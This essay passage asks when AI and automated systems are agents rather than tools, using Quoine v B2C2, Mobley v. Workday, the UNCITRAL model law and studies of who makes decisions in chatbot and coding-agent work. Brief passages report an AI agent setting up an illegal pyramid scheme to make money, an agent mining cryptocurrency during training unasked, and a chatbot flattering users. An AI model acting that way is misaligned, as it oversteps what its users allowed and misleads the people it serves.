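The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about how much human involvement is enough in the use of autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it, which Cao (2026) summarises in *What Makes Creation Human*. The first, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons. The second, tracing, is that what the system does must be traceable to identifiable people who understand its abilities and their own role in using it.

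A reason is more than an instruction. When a user asks for a cat in boots and gets one, the system has followed the instruction, but the model's default style and the options on the screen may have settled everything the user might have cared about, and may even shape what the user comes to like. In another example from Cao, a system may know that an artist used to like blue but not why there is now a reason to use it in this particular work.

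Cao, whose paper applies the idea to creative work, also finds the tracking condition harder to apply when people don't know their reasons in advance. Artists often discover what they are after by trying something and seeing what comes out. Cao therefore proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which has four requirements. The creator's reasons must be able to form and change during the work. The creator must reflect on the changes and accept or reject them. The new reasons must alter what happens next. And the creator must be able to refuse the system's default direction and start in another.

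By these standards, Allen's rewording of his prompts counts in his favour, but he meets the third requirement less well than Keirsey because Midjourney did not reliably follow his changes.

Cao accepts that tracking is not sufficient for authorship. Tracking is also hard for an outsider to check. Cao suggests questions creators can ask themselves, such as what kind of output they would reject even if it were visually impressive. An honest artist may find these questions useful, but a court would have only the artist's word for the answers.

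Two findings Cao reports suggest that outsiders judge such matters unreliably. People give a creator less credit as the creator gets more outside help, and this does not depend entirely on whether the helper is human or AI. In another study, reading a description of the AI as an "agent" led people to shift some of the credit from the artist to the developer, even though the artist had made the final selection.

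The most important consequence for the criterion is that a system can determine many features of a result and still remain under a person's control. A steward might make every decision on an estate for the same reasons the owner would have had. Cao cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman for the view that high automation and high human control can coexist. If that is right, counting the user's choices will sometimes understate the user's control.

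### Ends and means

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the question of who set the goal with the question of who chose the means of reaching it. Aristotle's steward chose the means to his master's goal, and an AI system that arranges a farewell lunch does the same for the office manager. Each is an instrument with respect to the goal and an agent with respect to the means. Anyone applying the criterion should therefore list the goal separately, so that it isn't overlooked among many choices about means.

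The line between ends and means depends on how the task is worded. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that bridle-making serves riding, which serves the art of war, so the end of one craft can be a means for another. If the manager asks for a table for twelve at a named restaurant, the system has little left to choose. If she asks for a farewell lunch, it chooses the restaurant. If she tells it to keep her staff happy, it may decide whether to hold a lunch at all. She set the goal in all three cases, but the third goal leaves most of the choices to the system. When a goal is that vague, the fact that the user set it is a weak reason for calling the system a tool.

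Means can also matter more than the end. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money, and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online for the physical work. The scheme served the user's goal, but he is shocked when he returns some weeks later, and he would never have agreed to it. People seldom state such limits when they set a goal, because they assume that whoever does the work will know them. A system that breaks these limits has made a substantive choice, even though it chose only the means.

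Sometimes nobody outside the system seems to have set the end. Krook reports that an AI agent at Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency during its training. The researchers wrote that the mining was neither requested in the prompts nor required for the task. This does not show that the agent wanted money, since training can produce behaviour with no identifiable purpose. But the mining was not a means to the end the researchers had set, so Aristotle could not have called the agent their instrument in that respect.

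## A trading program in Singapore

A person can make a choice that a program carries out much later, even if the person never expected it to. In April 2017 a trading program sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 250 times its market price in bitcoin, because its programmer had set a fallback price for when it had too little market data. The exchange cancelled the sales the next day, and the seller sued. Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract with nobody watching.

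### An empty order book

Quoine, the company that ran the exchange, also placed most of the standing offers on it, so that other traders always had someone to deal with. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April and forgot to update the program that placed these offers. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), which tried the case, found that Quoine received no warning because the alerts for such faults were off.

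Over the next six days the remaining offers to sell ether dwindled. This affected two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, who had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange continually used the offers on its books to estimate what it would cost them to buy back the ether they owed. A trader who owed 100 ether would normally need about 4 bitcoin, but if the only offers left were at 10 bitcoin per ether, the estimate would be 1,000 bitcoin. At 11.31 p.m. on 19 April the exchange's software calculated that Pulsar could no longer cover its loan, and began buying ether on its behalf at the best price available. It did the same for Tomita at 11.53.

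The software took the cheapest offers first and then more expensive ones, until it reached those of B2C2, an English trading company. B2C2's program normally took the 20 best orders on the exchange and ran them through a long chain of calculations to set its own price. The calculations could not start without a price, so Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed nearly all of the program, made it always include an artificial price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. With little or nothing else to work from, the program offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin, when the going rate was about 0.04.

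In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange did not check whether a buyer could pay, and the exchange's software spent about 3,000 bitcoin on Pulsar's behalf.

### Whether anyone knew

Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", so Quoine needed a reason why these trades were not binding. Its main argument was unilateral mistake. A contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows this. A Singapore court can also set a contract aside if the other party did not know of the mistake but ought to have, and behaved unconscionably.

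Both rules depend on what somebody knew when the contract was made, and here the traders learned only afterwards that their programs had made contracts. Quoine asked the judges to imagine the two sides meeting on an exchange floor that night, where anyone would have seen that the price was absurd. Four of the five appeal judges rejected this as "wholly artificial". The traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

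The opposite approach also has a problem, as the legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had pointed out after the trial. If a trader who is unaware of a contract cannot know about a mistake in it, anyone who trades by program is immune from the rule, however gross the mistake. But they also thought it unrealistic to credit a programmer with knowledge of a mistake that had not happened yet.

### The programmer's state of mind

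The majority still looked at the programmer, but asked about a kind of mistake rather than a particular one. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote in the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from that. They also considered anything that he, or whoever was running the program, learned between then and the trades. Otherwise a company could discover a fault at another firm and let its program go on exploiting it.

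On the evidence, Boonen had no such knowledge or plan. He wanted the program to keep running when data ran short, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had not thought about traders with borrowed ether, and he didn't know about Quoine's fault until after the trades. The trial judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, with damages still to be assessed.

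Besides its ruling on programmers, the majority had another reason to reject the defence, at least in its stricter form. Both programs had worked as their designers intended, so the majority saw no mistake about the price. Pulsar had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, but a false assumption about the circumstances does not usually undo a contract.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, thought the majority's question almost impossible to answer in favour of the mistaken party. A programmer can nearly always imagine extreme market conditions in which a sensible trader would pay the price, and so can deny knowing that only a mistake could lead to a sale. Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he thought judges should consider what was happening in the market that day, as they do when people make contracts in person.

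Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2 had in effect answered this at 6.15 the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority considered the email irrelevant because it came after the trades. Mance would have let a court undo the trades if no innocent third party had since relied on them. His approach seems fairer in this case, but it leaves everyone less certain that a trade will stand when they decide what to do next. B2C2's program, for example, had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

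### The developer as a third source of choices

The judges agreed on where the price came from, though they disagreed about whether the bargain should stand. B2C2's program placed its orders without anyone's approval, so it was an agent by Karnofsky's definition. Under the criterion, however, it was a tool with respect to the fallback price, because Boonen had chosen the figure and the program only applied it. He first entered "a very high number", then 50, then 10, and the fallback price changed to match each time. This is much better evidence of control than Allen had for his prompts.

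Boonen was the program's developer and, as a director of B2C2, more or less its user too. The buyers, Pulsar and Tomita, had not written the software that bought ether for them, and it did so without first checking with them. People at Quoine had decided beforehand that it should pay the best available price, whatever that was. If we left those people out and considered only Pulsar and the software, we would have to attribute this choice to the software and call it an agent.

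The criterion should therefore be amended so that a system counts as an agent in a task to the extent that it makes and carries out substantive choices that neither its user nor its developer has already settled.

This works only if we limit what we credit to the developer, since otherwise no program could ever be an agent. Boonen chose the price the program would ask for ether when it had no other price to work from, but he did not decide that anyone would pay it, and he never considered this a real possibility. In Dretske's terms, his line of code was a structuring cause of the sale, and the empty order book helped to trigger it. Similarly, Quoine was responsible for the missing check on buyers' balances, but its chief technical officer called this poor design and an oversight, so it would be wrong to say anybody chose to leave it out.

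### Deterministic, predictable and chosen

The majority limited its rule to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. It then put this "another way" by saying that such a program does just what its programmer told it to do. But being deterministic and doing what the programmer said are separate properties, and being predictable is different from both.

| | Same input, same output? | Can anyone say beforehand what it will do? | Did a person choose the result? |
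|---|---|---|---|
| B2C2's fallback price | Yes | Yes, by reading the code | Yes |
| B2C2's ordinary prices | Yes | Only by working through the calculations | Boonen chose the method but not each price |
| A lottery machine | No | Only the odds | The operator chose the odds but not the winner |
| A trained network with no randomness | Yes | Often only by running it | The developer chose the training but few of the answers |

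The second row shows that one of the properties can be present without another, even in B2C2's simple program. On an ordinary day, its prices followed strictly from the orders on the exchange, but Boonen had not picked each one. He had probably not even picked the 9.99999, since it looks like the program calculated it from his 10.

A result can also be predictable even though nobody chose it. Suppose a chatbot praises every question it receives. Within a day its users will expect this, but the developer may never have wanted it. The praise may be a by-product of training the model on ratings from people who liked being praised.

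Randomness doesn't settle the matter either. A random draw makes a system non-deterministic, but it is not a choice by the system, just as the noise Midjourney starts from is not. An engineer can usually remove the deliberate randomness from a language model by changing a setting. The model will then give the same answer to the same question every time, apart from small rounding effects. That makes it deterministic, but people still make no more of its choices than they did before.

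### When nobody wrote the price

Suppose B2C2 replaced Boonen's program with a neural network trained on years of trading records. An automatic procedure would adjust millions of numbers inside the network until its trades became more profitable. B2C2's engineers would choose the records, the measure of profit and the tests. Suppose also that the order book emptied one night and the network offered ether at 10 bitcoin.

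No line of code contains this price, so the engineers cannot change it directly. They could train the network further on examples of empty markets, but this might also alter its prices on ordinary days. Or they could add a written rule that blocks any offer above twice the last price. The limit would then be their choice, as 10 was Boonen's, but the network would still choose the prices within it.

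Engineers do choose some of a network's dispositions. If they reward it for refusing to trade when data is missing, and it learns to refuse, the refusal is largely their doing. The majority also considered what people learn later, which suggests that engineers who discover in testing that the network asks absurd prices in an empty market, and release it anyway, have accepted that behaviour even though they did not design it. As with users, however, foresight is only evidence, because knowing that the network tends to ask too much is different from having chosen a price of 10.

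That leaves dispositions that nobody intended or noticed. If the network arrived at 10 by processing the state of the market, then the system determined the price and, under the amended criterion, was an agent in setting that price. It is a little odd that Boonen's program could be a tool and the network an agent when both placed identical orders on the same night, but this follows from a criterion that depends on where a choice came from instead of what a program did.

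The majority's legal test would also work poorly for the network. Its engineers might never have thought about an empty market, and the defence of mistake would then usually fail. So a company could be safer the less it understood its own system, unless a court found that its engineers ought to have known better. Mance's test would work as before, because it does not depend on how the program reached its price.

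Daley (2019) quotes the trial judge's remark that the programs in this case "do and only do what they have been programmed to do", and notes that he avoided laying down precise principles. The judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Marshall, in *The rise of AI in legal practice*, also thinks courts are likely to consider the questions in *Quoine* again.

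### The UNCITRAL model law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that covers both kinds of program (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL laws.

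The model law applies to systems that operate "in a deterministic or non-deterministic manner". In the official guide, UNCITRAL equates deterministic systems with rule-based ones and describes unpredictability as the key feature of AI, which again conflates the three properties. The guide also makes a distinction that is more useful for the criterion, which is that ordinary automated systems perform predefined actions, while AI systems can also perform actions to achieve predefined objectives. Using Boonen's fallback price was a predefined action. A network trained to make a profit has an objective, and its developers leave undecided much of what it does to achieve it.

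Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Like the patent office's label for AI, this description does not depend on who made the choices in a given case. It ensures that a contract can always be traced to a person, so it is not evidence against calling the same system an agent under the criterion.

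UNCITRAL considered adding a rule about state of mind, under which a court would look at how somebody had designed the system and the circumstances in which they put it into operation. The rule would have been close to the majority's approach in *Quoine*. The commission omitted it because national laws and the possible circumstances vary so much, and left judges to identify the relevant factors.

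It did include an optional rule, Article 8, on unexpected actions. One party may not rely on an action by the other's system if the other could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. Pulsar could probably meet the first condition, since few people expect to pay 250 times the market price. The second is harder, because the article does not specify when B2C2 must have known. Boonen knew nothing about the trades at midnight but suspected a breakdown by breakfast, so the majority and Mance could have much the same disagreement under Article 8. Quoine's term about irreversible orders might also exclude the article, because parties can agree to different terms.

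The model law was drafted on the assumption that traders often use systems that another company runs and have little control over how they are programmed. In *Quoine*, by contrast, Boonen could open his own code and change a number. A business that rents its trading software may be unable to change that number or even find out what it is. The model law still attributes the software's actions to the business that uses it, and leaves any claim against the supplier to other law.

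## Workday's screening of job applicants

Thousands of employers rent their hiring software from Workday, and a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, is suing Workday instead of the employers. His case depends on whether a software vendor can be an employer's "agent". So far, the judge has answered largely by considering who decides which applicants to reject, so the reasoning in *Mobley v. Workday* is closer to the criterion than the reasoning in most cases about agents.

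### More than a hundred rejections

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) gives Mobley's account. He is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, and he has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Since 2017 he has applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, and he says all of them turned him down. One job, at Hewlett Packard, matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for a job at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

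Mobley usually found a job on a site such as LinkedIn and followed a link to a Workday page on the employer's website, where he uploaded his résumé. Some employers also required a Workday-branded personality test. Workday promised on its website to save employers time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Dispositioning means deciding what happens to an application. Mobley alleged that the software had learned from biased data, and that such software can infer race or age from details like an applicant's college.

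He sued in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let part of the second proceed in July 2024. The federal laws he relied on prohibit discrimination by employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin rejected his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claim that Workday intended to discriminate. He also claimed disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Lin allowed this claim on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent.

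Like Baer in *Lindsay*, she had to take the allegations as true at this stage, and she asked only whether they made Mobley's claim plausible. She made no finding about what Workday's software had done, and Mobley still has to prove that it rejected him, or even scored him.

### "In a rote way"

In the most important sentence of the order, Lin writes that the software, by Mobley's account, takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

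Lin gave two examples of software whose vendor would not be an agent. In one, an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and then removes everyone over forty. In the other, an employer sends rejections by email. Both programs are also tools under the criterion, because the employer chose the age limit in the first example and had already decided whom to reject in the second. The spreadsheet is like the printer who drew Andrien's map but did not decide what was on it.

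Lin also used a second test, which can give a different answer. She wrote that courts look at the function an employer has delegated, not at how the agent performs it. In *Spirt*, a 1982 federal appeals case, an outside administrator calculated pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The administrator was liable because the employer had handed over responsibility for benefits, regardless of whether people or a program did the arithmetic.

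Suppose an employer gives a temporary clerk some job applications and five requirements, and tells him to reject anyone who doesn't meet all five. The employer has delegated the function of rejecting applicants but kept the choice of criteria. The clerk is an agent if delegating the function is enough, but not if an agent must do more than apply the employer's criteria. Lin did not have to choose between these tests, because Mobley alleged that employers had delegated both the function and the choice of criteria.

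The rejection's 1:50 a.m. timestamp is good evidence that a machine sent it, but weak evidence about who made the substantive choice. See and Tyman (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday*, point out that the employer might have set a minimum qualification, which software can check as quickly as anything else. To find out who made the choice, Mobley would need to see the rule or score that the software applied.

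### The vendor and the program

Mobley's alleged agent is Workday, the company. Lin does write of "an automated agent", but a program cannot be a defendant or pay damages.

The difference matters in a hypothetical case that Lin put to Workday's lawyers. A vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know that it does so. The lawyers acknowledged that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It appeared to Lin that nobody would be liable if the vendor could not be liable as an agent.

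In this hypothetical, the vendor has made the choice and the software applies it, just as B2C2's program applied Boonen's fallback price. The vendor would be an agent in Lin's sense, and the program would be a tool under the amended criterion. If instead a model had learned from past hiring to mark down graduates of those colleges, without anyone at the vendor intending it, the program would have determined the choice, but the applicant would still sue the vendor. A ruling that Workday was an agent would therefore not show whether its software was one.

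The hypothetical also supports vendor liability in general better than it supports Mobley's remaining claim. Disparate impact does not require intent, so he could presumably have sued the employers. But he would have had to bring many suits, and might never have learned which employers used which features.

### Agency law requires control

Congress did not define "agent" in these laws. In *Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a term with a settled meaning in the common law (law developed through judges' decisions), courts should normally give it that meaning. The usual reference for agency is the Restatement, a summary published by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars.

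Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) says that agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty.

The principal and the agent must both be legal persons, which includes companies. According to Powell, the Restatement currently treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the person who uses them. This rules out the program as an agent no matter how many choices it makes, much like the patent office's rule that AI systems are instruments. It is less clear whose instrument a rented program is. The employer uses Workday's software to fill a job, but Workday could also be said to use it to provide a screening service. Workday looks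 like a seller of tools if the program is the employer's instrument, but more like a recruiter that works by computer if the program is Workday's own.

The larger problem is that the Restatement requires the principal to have control over the agent, whereas the criterion counts a system as an agent when the user has not settled the choices. When an employer determines less about the screening, the case for agency therefore becomes stronger under the criterion but weaker under the Restatement.

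Lin's order is closer to the criterion. It treats a lack of control as a reason to hold Workday liable, and it doesn't cite the Restatement. Workday had relied on *Miller*, an earlier appeals decision that individual supervisors are not liable as their employer's agents. The court in *Miller* reasoned in part that employers control their supervisors closely enough to stop them from discriminating. Lin replied that nobody had alleged that Workday's customers controlled it or its tools that closely.

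This conflict affects legal advice. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, suggested that vendors could reduce their risk by making sure employers always control how the software is used in hiring decisions. The advice makes sense under Lin's order, because the software does only rote work if the employer sets all the criteria. Under the Restatement, however, the same control would help show that the vendor is an agent.

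### A right that nobody uses

In *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), Cheng-chi Chang, a research fellow at New York University's law school, tries to reconcile the two. Chang argues that the Restatement requires only that the principal have a right to control the agent, whether or not the principal uses it. According to one of its comments, failing to exercise the right "does not eliminate it", and somebody can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control the agent's professional judgement. Chang says that employers keep a right to control Workday because they can end the contract, turn features off or reconfigure them, audit the results and overrule individual decisions, and that they have handed over only the moment-to-moment screening. Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion".

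Suppose a landlord hires a property manager to choose tenants and never gives her instructions, though he may at any time. She is his agent in law because he has the right to instruct her, and she is also an agent under the criterion because she chooses the tenants. If he starts naming each tenant himself, she is still his agent in law, but under the criterion she only carries out his choices. If he instead leases the whole building to a company that may sublet to anyone it likes, the company makes all the choices but is not his agent in law. The law and the criterion therefore agree that someone is an agent when the principal has a right to control them and doesn't use it, and Chang's argument places Workday in the same position as the manager.

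The landlord can use his right whenever he wants because he knows what telling the manager to accept pets would mean, but an employer that cannot see why an applicant scored badly may not know what to change. Under the criterion, a veto counts for little if nobody has a real opportunity to use it. Chang's reading of the Restatement is more generous, although choosing not to use a right is different from being unable to use it effectively.

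Vendors can object that they are independent contractors, who agree to deliver a result and do the work in their own way. Chang replies that calling a vendor an independent contractor in the contract doesn't settle its status, because under the Restatement, that depends on whether the elements of agency are present in fact. This doesn't answer the vendors' objection that one of those elements, control, is missing.

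A better reply is that someone can be both an independent contractor and an agent. A lawyer with her own practice is an independent contractor, and her client can't tell her how to cross-examine a witness. She is still his agent, though, and must settle the case if he tells her to. Chang cites a 2020 appeals decision that distinguishes the "minimal level of control" needed for agency from the closer control that makes an agent an employee. For Workday to be their agent, then, its customers need some control over the work it does for them, but not over how it builds its models.

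Some of the powers on Chang's list are weak evidence of this. Anyone can cancel a weather service or ignore its forecast, and that doesn't make the forecaster their agent. An employer that overrules a rejection is controlling its own decision more than Workday's work. The power to reconfigure a feature is stronger evidence, especially if an employer can, for example, set the software to disregard gaps in employment. If the employer can only turn the feature on or off, the objection is fairly strong. The answer depends on the settings Workday offers, which Chang's essay doesn't examine in detail.

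California largely avoided this problem in October 2025. Under its new regulations, anyone who does a job for an employer that employers have traditionally done themselves is an agent, even if software makes some or all of the decisions. Chang takes this as a sign that state law, Lin's orders and the Restatement broadly agree. But the definition Chang quotes doesn't mention control, so it supports Lin's emphasis on delegated functions more than it supports the Restatement.

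### One vacancy at three settings

Chang distinguishes a vendor that is an agent from one that only supplies a tool by how much weight its software has in the decision. A database that doesn't score applicants has no weight. Chang gives the software's recommendations the same weight as automatic rejections if recruiters almost never depart from them. Suppose a bank advertises for a branch clerk, receives 400 applications and has time for 20 interviews.

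**The bank's own cut-off.** The bank requires two years' experience of handling cash, and the software rejects the 150 people who say on the application form that they don't have it. The software only applies a requirement the bank chose, so it is a tool and its vendor is not an agent under Lin's order. This would change slightly if the software read résumés to work out who had the experience. It would then have to decide whether a summer on a market stall counts, which could be the only choice that matters to an applicant who had worked on one.

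**A ranking that recruiters read.** The software compares each résumé with the advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", as Workday's Candidate Skills Match does. Recruiters then choose whom to interview. Suppose 18 of the 20 people they choose are labelled "strong". The recruiters may have followed the labels, or they may have read the files carefully and used the same criteria as the software. Counting how often recruiters depart from the ranking can't distinguish these explanations, so Chang's sign of rubber-stamping is incomplete. The bank could find out more by giving recruiters old files with some of the labels swapped, to see whether they choose whoever is now marked "strong" or mostly the same people as before. The first result would show that they were following the labels, and the second that they were making their own judgments. But if recruiters open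 only the top 50 files, the ranking alone has eliminated the other 350 applicants.

**Automatic rejection by a learned score.** The vendor trains a model on the records of the bank's existing clerks. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and the software rejects everyone below 60. The bank chose the cutoff, but unless it knows what the score measures, it has mostly chosen how many people to reject, not which ones. The vendor chose the training data and what the model should predict, and the model ranked the applicants. Under the criterion, the system is an agent in choosing whom to reject.

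| | Bank's own cut-off | Ranking that recruiters read | Automatic rejection by a learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who determines which applicants fail** | The bank | The recruiters, the software or both, depending on how recruiters use the labels | Mostly the model, within limits set by the bank and the vendor |
| **Who executes the rejection** | The software | The recruiters | The software |
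| **The software, under the criterion** | Tool | Adviser | Agent |
| **The vendor, by Chang's boundary** | Not an agent | An agent if recruiters rubber-stamp the labels | An agent |

The learned score raises a further difficulty because the bank's history helped produce it. If its managers preferred recent graduates for years, the model may mark down someone who graduated in 1995. In Dretske's terms, the managers' past decisions are among the structuring causes of the rejection. Still, it would be a stretch to call their preference a criterion that the bank set, even if a vendor could call the result a faithful application of the employer's preferences. Nobody at the bank decided to apply the preference to this applicant, and the managers may not have known they had it.

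Workday disputes that any of its products rejects people in this way. It told the court that its AI cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer.

Chang excludes a company that publishes a model for anyone to download. If the bank ran such a model on its own computers, the model might reject the same 380 people for the same reasons, but the publisher would not be the bank's agent because it never agreed to act for the bank. The criterion would classify the program the same way in both cases, but the legal result differs because agency is a relationship between persons.

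### A billion rejections

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and had been "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined this denial as Workday's AI scoring, sorting, ranking or screening an application without recommending the person, and then either sending the result to the employer or rejecting the applicant automatically.

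People the software screened only on criteria the employer chose are therefore not included. But a "low" label could be enough even if a recruiter made the final decision, because Lin counts more than automatic rejection as taking part in a decision. Her theory covers advisers, which the criterion treats as less than full agents. She left open which scores count as a recommendation, including whether "good" is enough or only "strong" is.

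Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might join, because 1.1 billion applications "were rejected using Workday" in the period. Chang describes these as applications that Workday processed. Under either description, the figure would include every applicant whom a recruiter turned down by hand in Workday's system, so it does not show how many its AI rejected. Lin noted that the estimate ignored the limits in her definition and added that widespread discrimination, if it occurred, would be no reason to withhold notice.

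In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she relied on the allegation that Workday designs, develops and operates its screening tools from California. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

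On November 10, 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that over 11,500 organisations use its software, that each customer turns on and configures the disputed features, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000.

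Workday also argues that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. Chang's boundary unintentionally supports this argument, because if a vendor is an agent only where recruiters rubber-stamp its rankings, Workday could be an agent for one bank and a supplier of tools for another, or even for two recruiters at the same bank. In 2025 Lin avoided this problem by defining the common issue as whether the AI's recommendations disadvantage older applicants, however much weight each employer gives them. That is a sensible way to investigate a biased score, but it does not establish who chose to reject a particular person.

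Workday's most interesting evidence is that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If the features made no difference to who got an interview, they determined nothing that matters. But the similarity shows very little, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply. Comparing similar vacancies at the same employers before and after they turned on a feature would better show whether it changed who got interviews. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

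## Measuring who set the requirements in 638 conversations

Nobody outside Workday and its customers can yet tell which choices its software made for a particular vacancy. Conversations with chatbots are easier to study because most of the requests and proposals are in writing. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used such conversations to measure how much people and language models each contributed to the goals of their joint work. Their method, CoTrace, comes close to a numerical version of the criterion.

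They give the example of two students. One types every word of an essay developed over twenty turns with a chatbot, but the chatbot proposed the thesis. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the chatbot as a typist. Software that looks for machine-written text would flag the second student and miss the first.

### From a conversation to a score

CoTrace treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements. A requirement is the smallest condition on the result that someone can check separately with a yes-or-no answer. If the outcome is a one-day plan for Manhattan, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. Language models do most of the analysis, in four steps.

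1. A model divides each message into single actions, such as asking, proposing or supplying code, and links each action to an outcome. It labels the action as shaping (proposing a goal, idea or requirement), executing (producing output) or neither.
2. A model lists the requirements for each outcome and records which actions created, revised or deleted them.
3. A model scores how strongly each action influenced each requirement. Supplying useful context earns 1 to 3, dealing with the requirement directly earns 4 or 5, and an unrelated action gets nothing.
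4. A program adds up the scores for each speaker and role.

If I(a → r) is the influence of action a on requirement r, the contribution of speaker p in role ρ is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r), summed over the actions a that p performed in role ρ.

Adding up the credit over all the requirements gives each speaker's totals for shaping and executing. Suppose a user asks for a relaxed afternoon and the chatbot proposes a rest stop. If the request scores 3 and the proposal 5, the user gets 3/8 of the shaping credit for the stop, even though she never mentioned it.

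One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations and accepted 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. So most of what CoTrace finds is correct. But the researcher checked only items the models had extracted, so these figures don't show how much CoTrace misses.

Kim and colleagues also corrupted the labels at random, and errors in 30% of them moved the chatbots' share of shaping by only 0.7 percentage points. But random errors largely cancel out, whereas a different judge can make systematic ones. GPT-5.2, which did most of the analysis, traced 37% of requirements to the assistant. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77% to it and produced about 2.7 times as many requirements. Two larger models agreed with GPT-5.2 much more closely, so the small model was probably a poor judge.

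### People set the direction

The 638 conversations come from ShareChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and cover writing, programming, data analysis and planning. Of these, 280 were with OpenAI's models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and 105 were with Google's, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro. The rest were with Grok and Perplexity, in unknown versions. The named models are all well behind those of late 2026, so the results describe an earlier generation of chatbots.

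Users supplied 75–89% of the shaping, depending on the type of task, and the models supplied 96–99% of the execution. The models rarely set the overall outcome, but they contributed more to subgoals and more still to individual requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users. The models' requirements were often details that users seldom specify, such as technical constraints or checks that a calculation is correct.

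CoTrace counts many choices as execution. A chatbot that drafts a paragraph on request is executing, but it also chooses the wording, order and examples, which are the expressive elements of an essay. The 75–89% is therefore people's share of shaping the stated aims, and their share of all the substantive choices was probably smaller.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model attributed each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what language to write in.

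Whether Claude made most of the decisions depends on how much planning counts. If planning decisions carry a fraction w of the weight, Claude's share is

0.3w + 0.8(1 − w),

which is exactly half when w is 0.6. Anyone who gives planning more than 60% of the weight will conclude that users made most of the decisions, and anyone who gives it less will conclude that Claude did.

### The micro decisions

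Kim and colleagues also had ten people plan a day out for their visiting parents with a chatbot. The participants rated each side's contribution from 1 to 5, looked at the CoTrace analysis of their own conversation, and then rated both sides again. On average, they lowered the rating of their own contribution to execution by 1.8 points and raised the chatbot's by 0.5. The questionnaire's example of execution was "determining where to go or not to go", which counts as determining under the criterion. So the participants in effect concluded that they had chosen less of the trip than they had thought.

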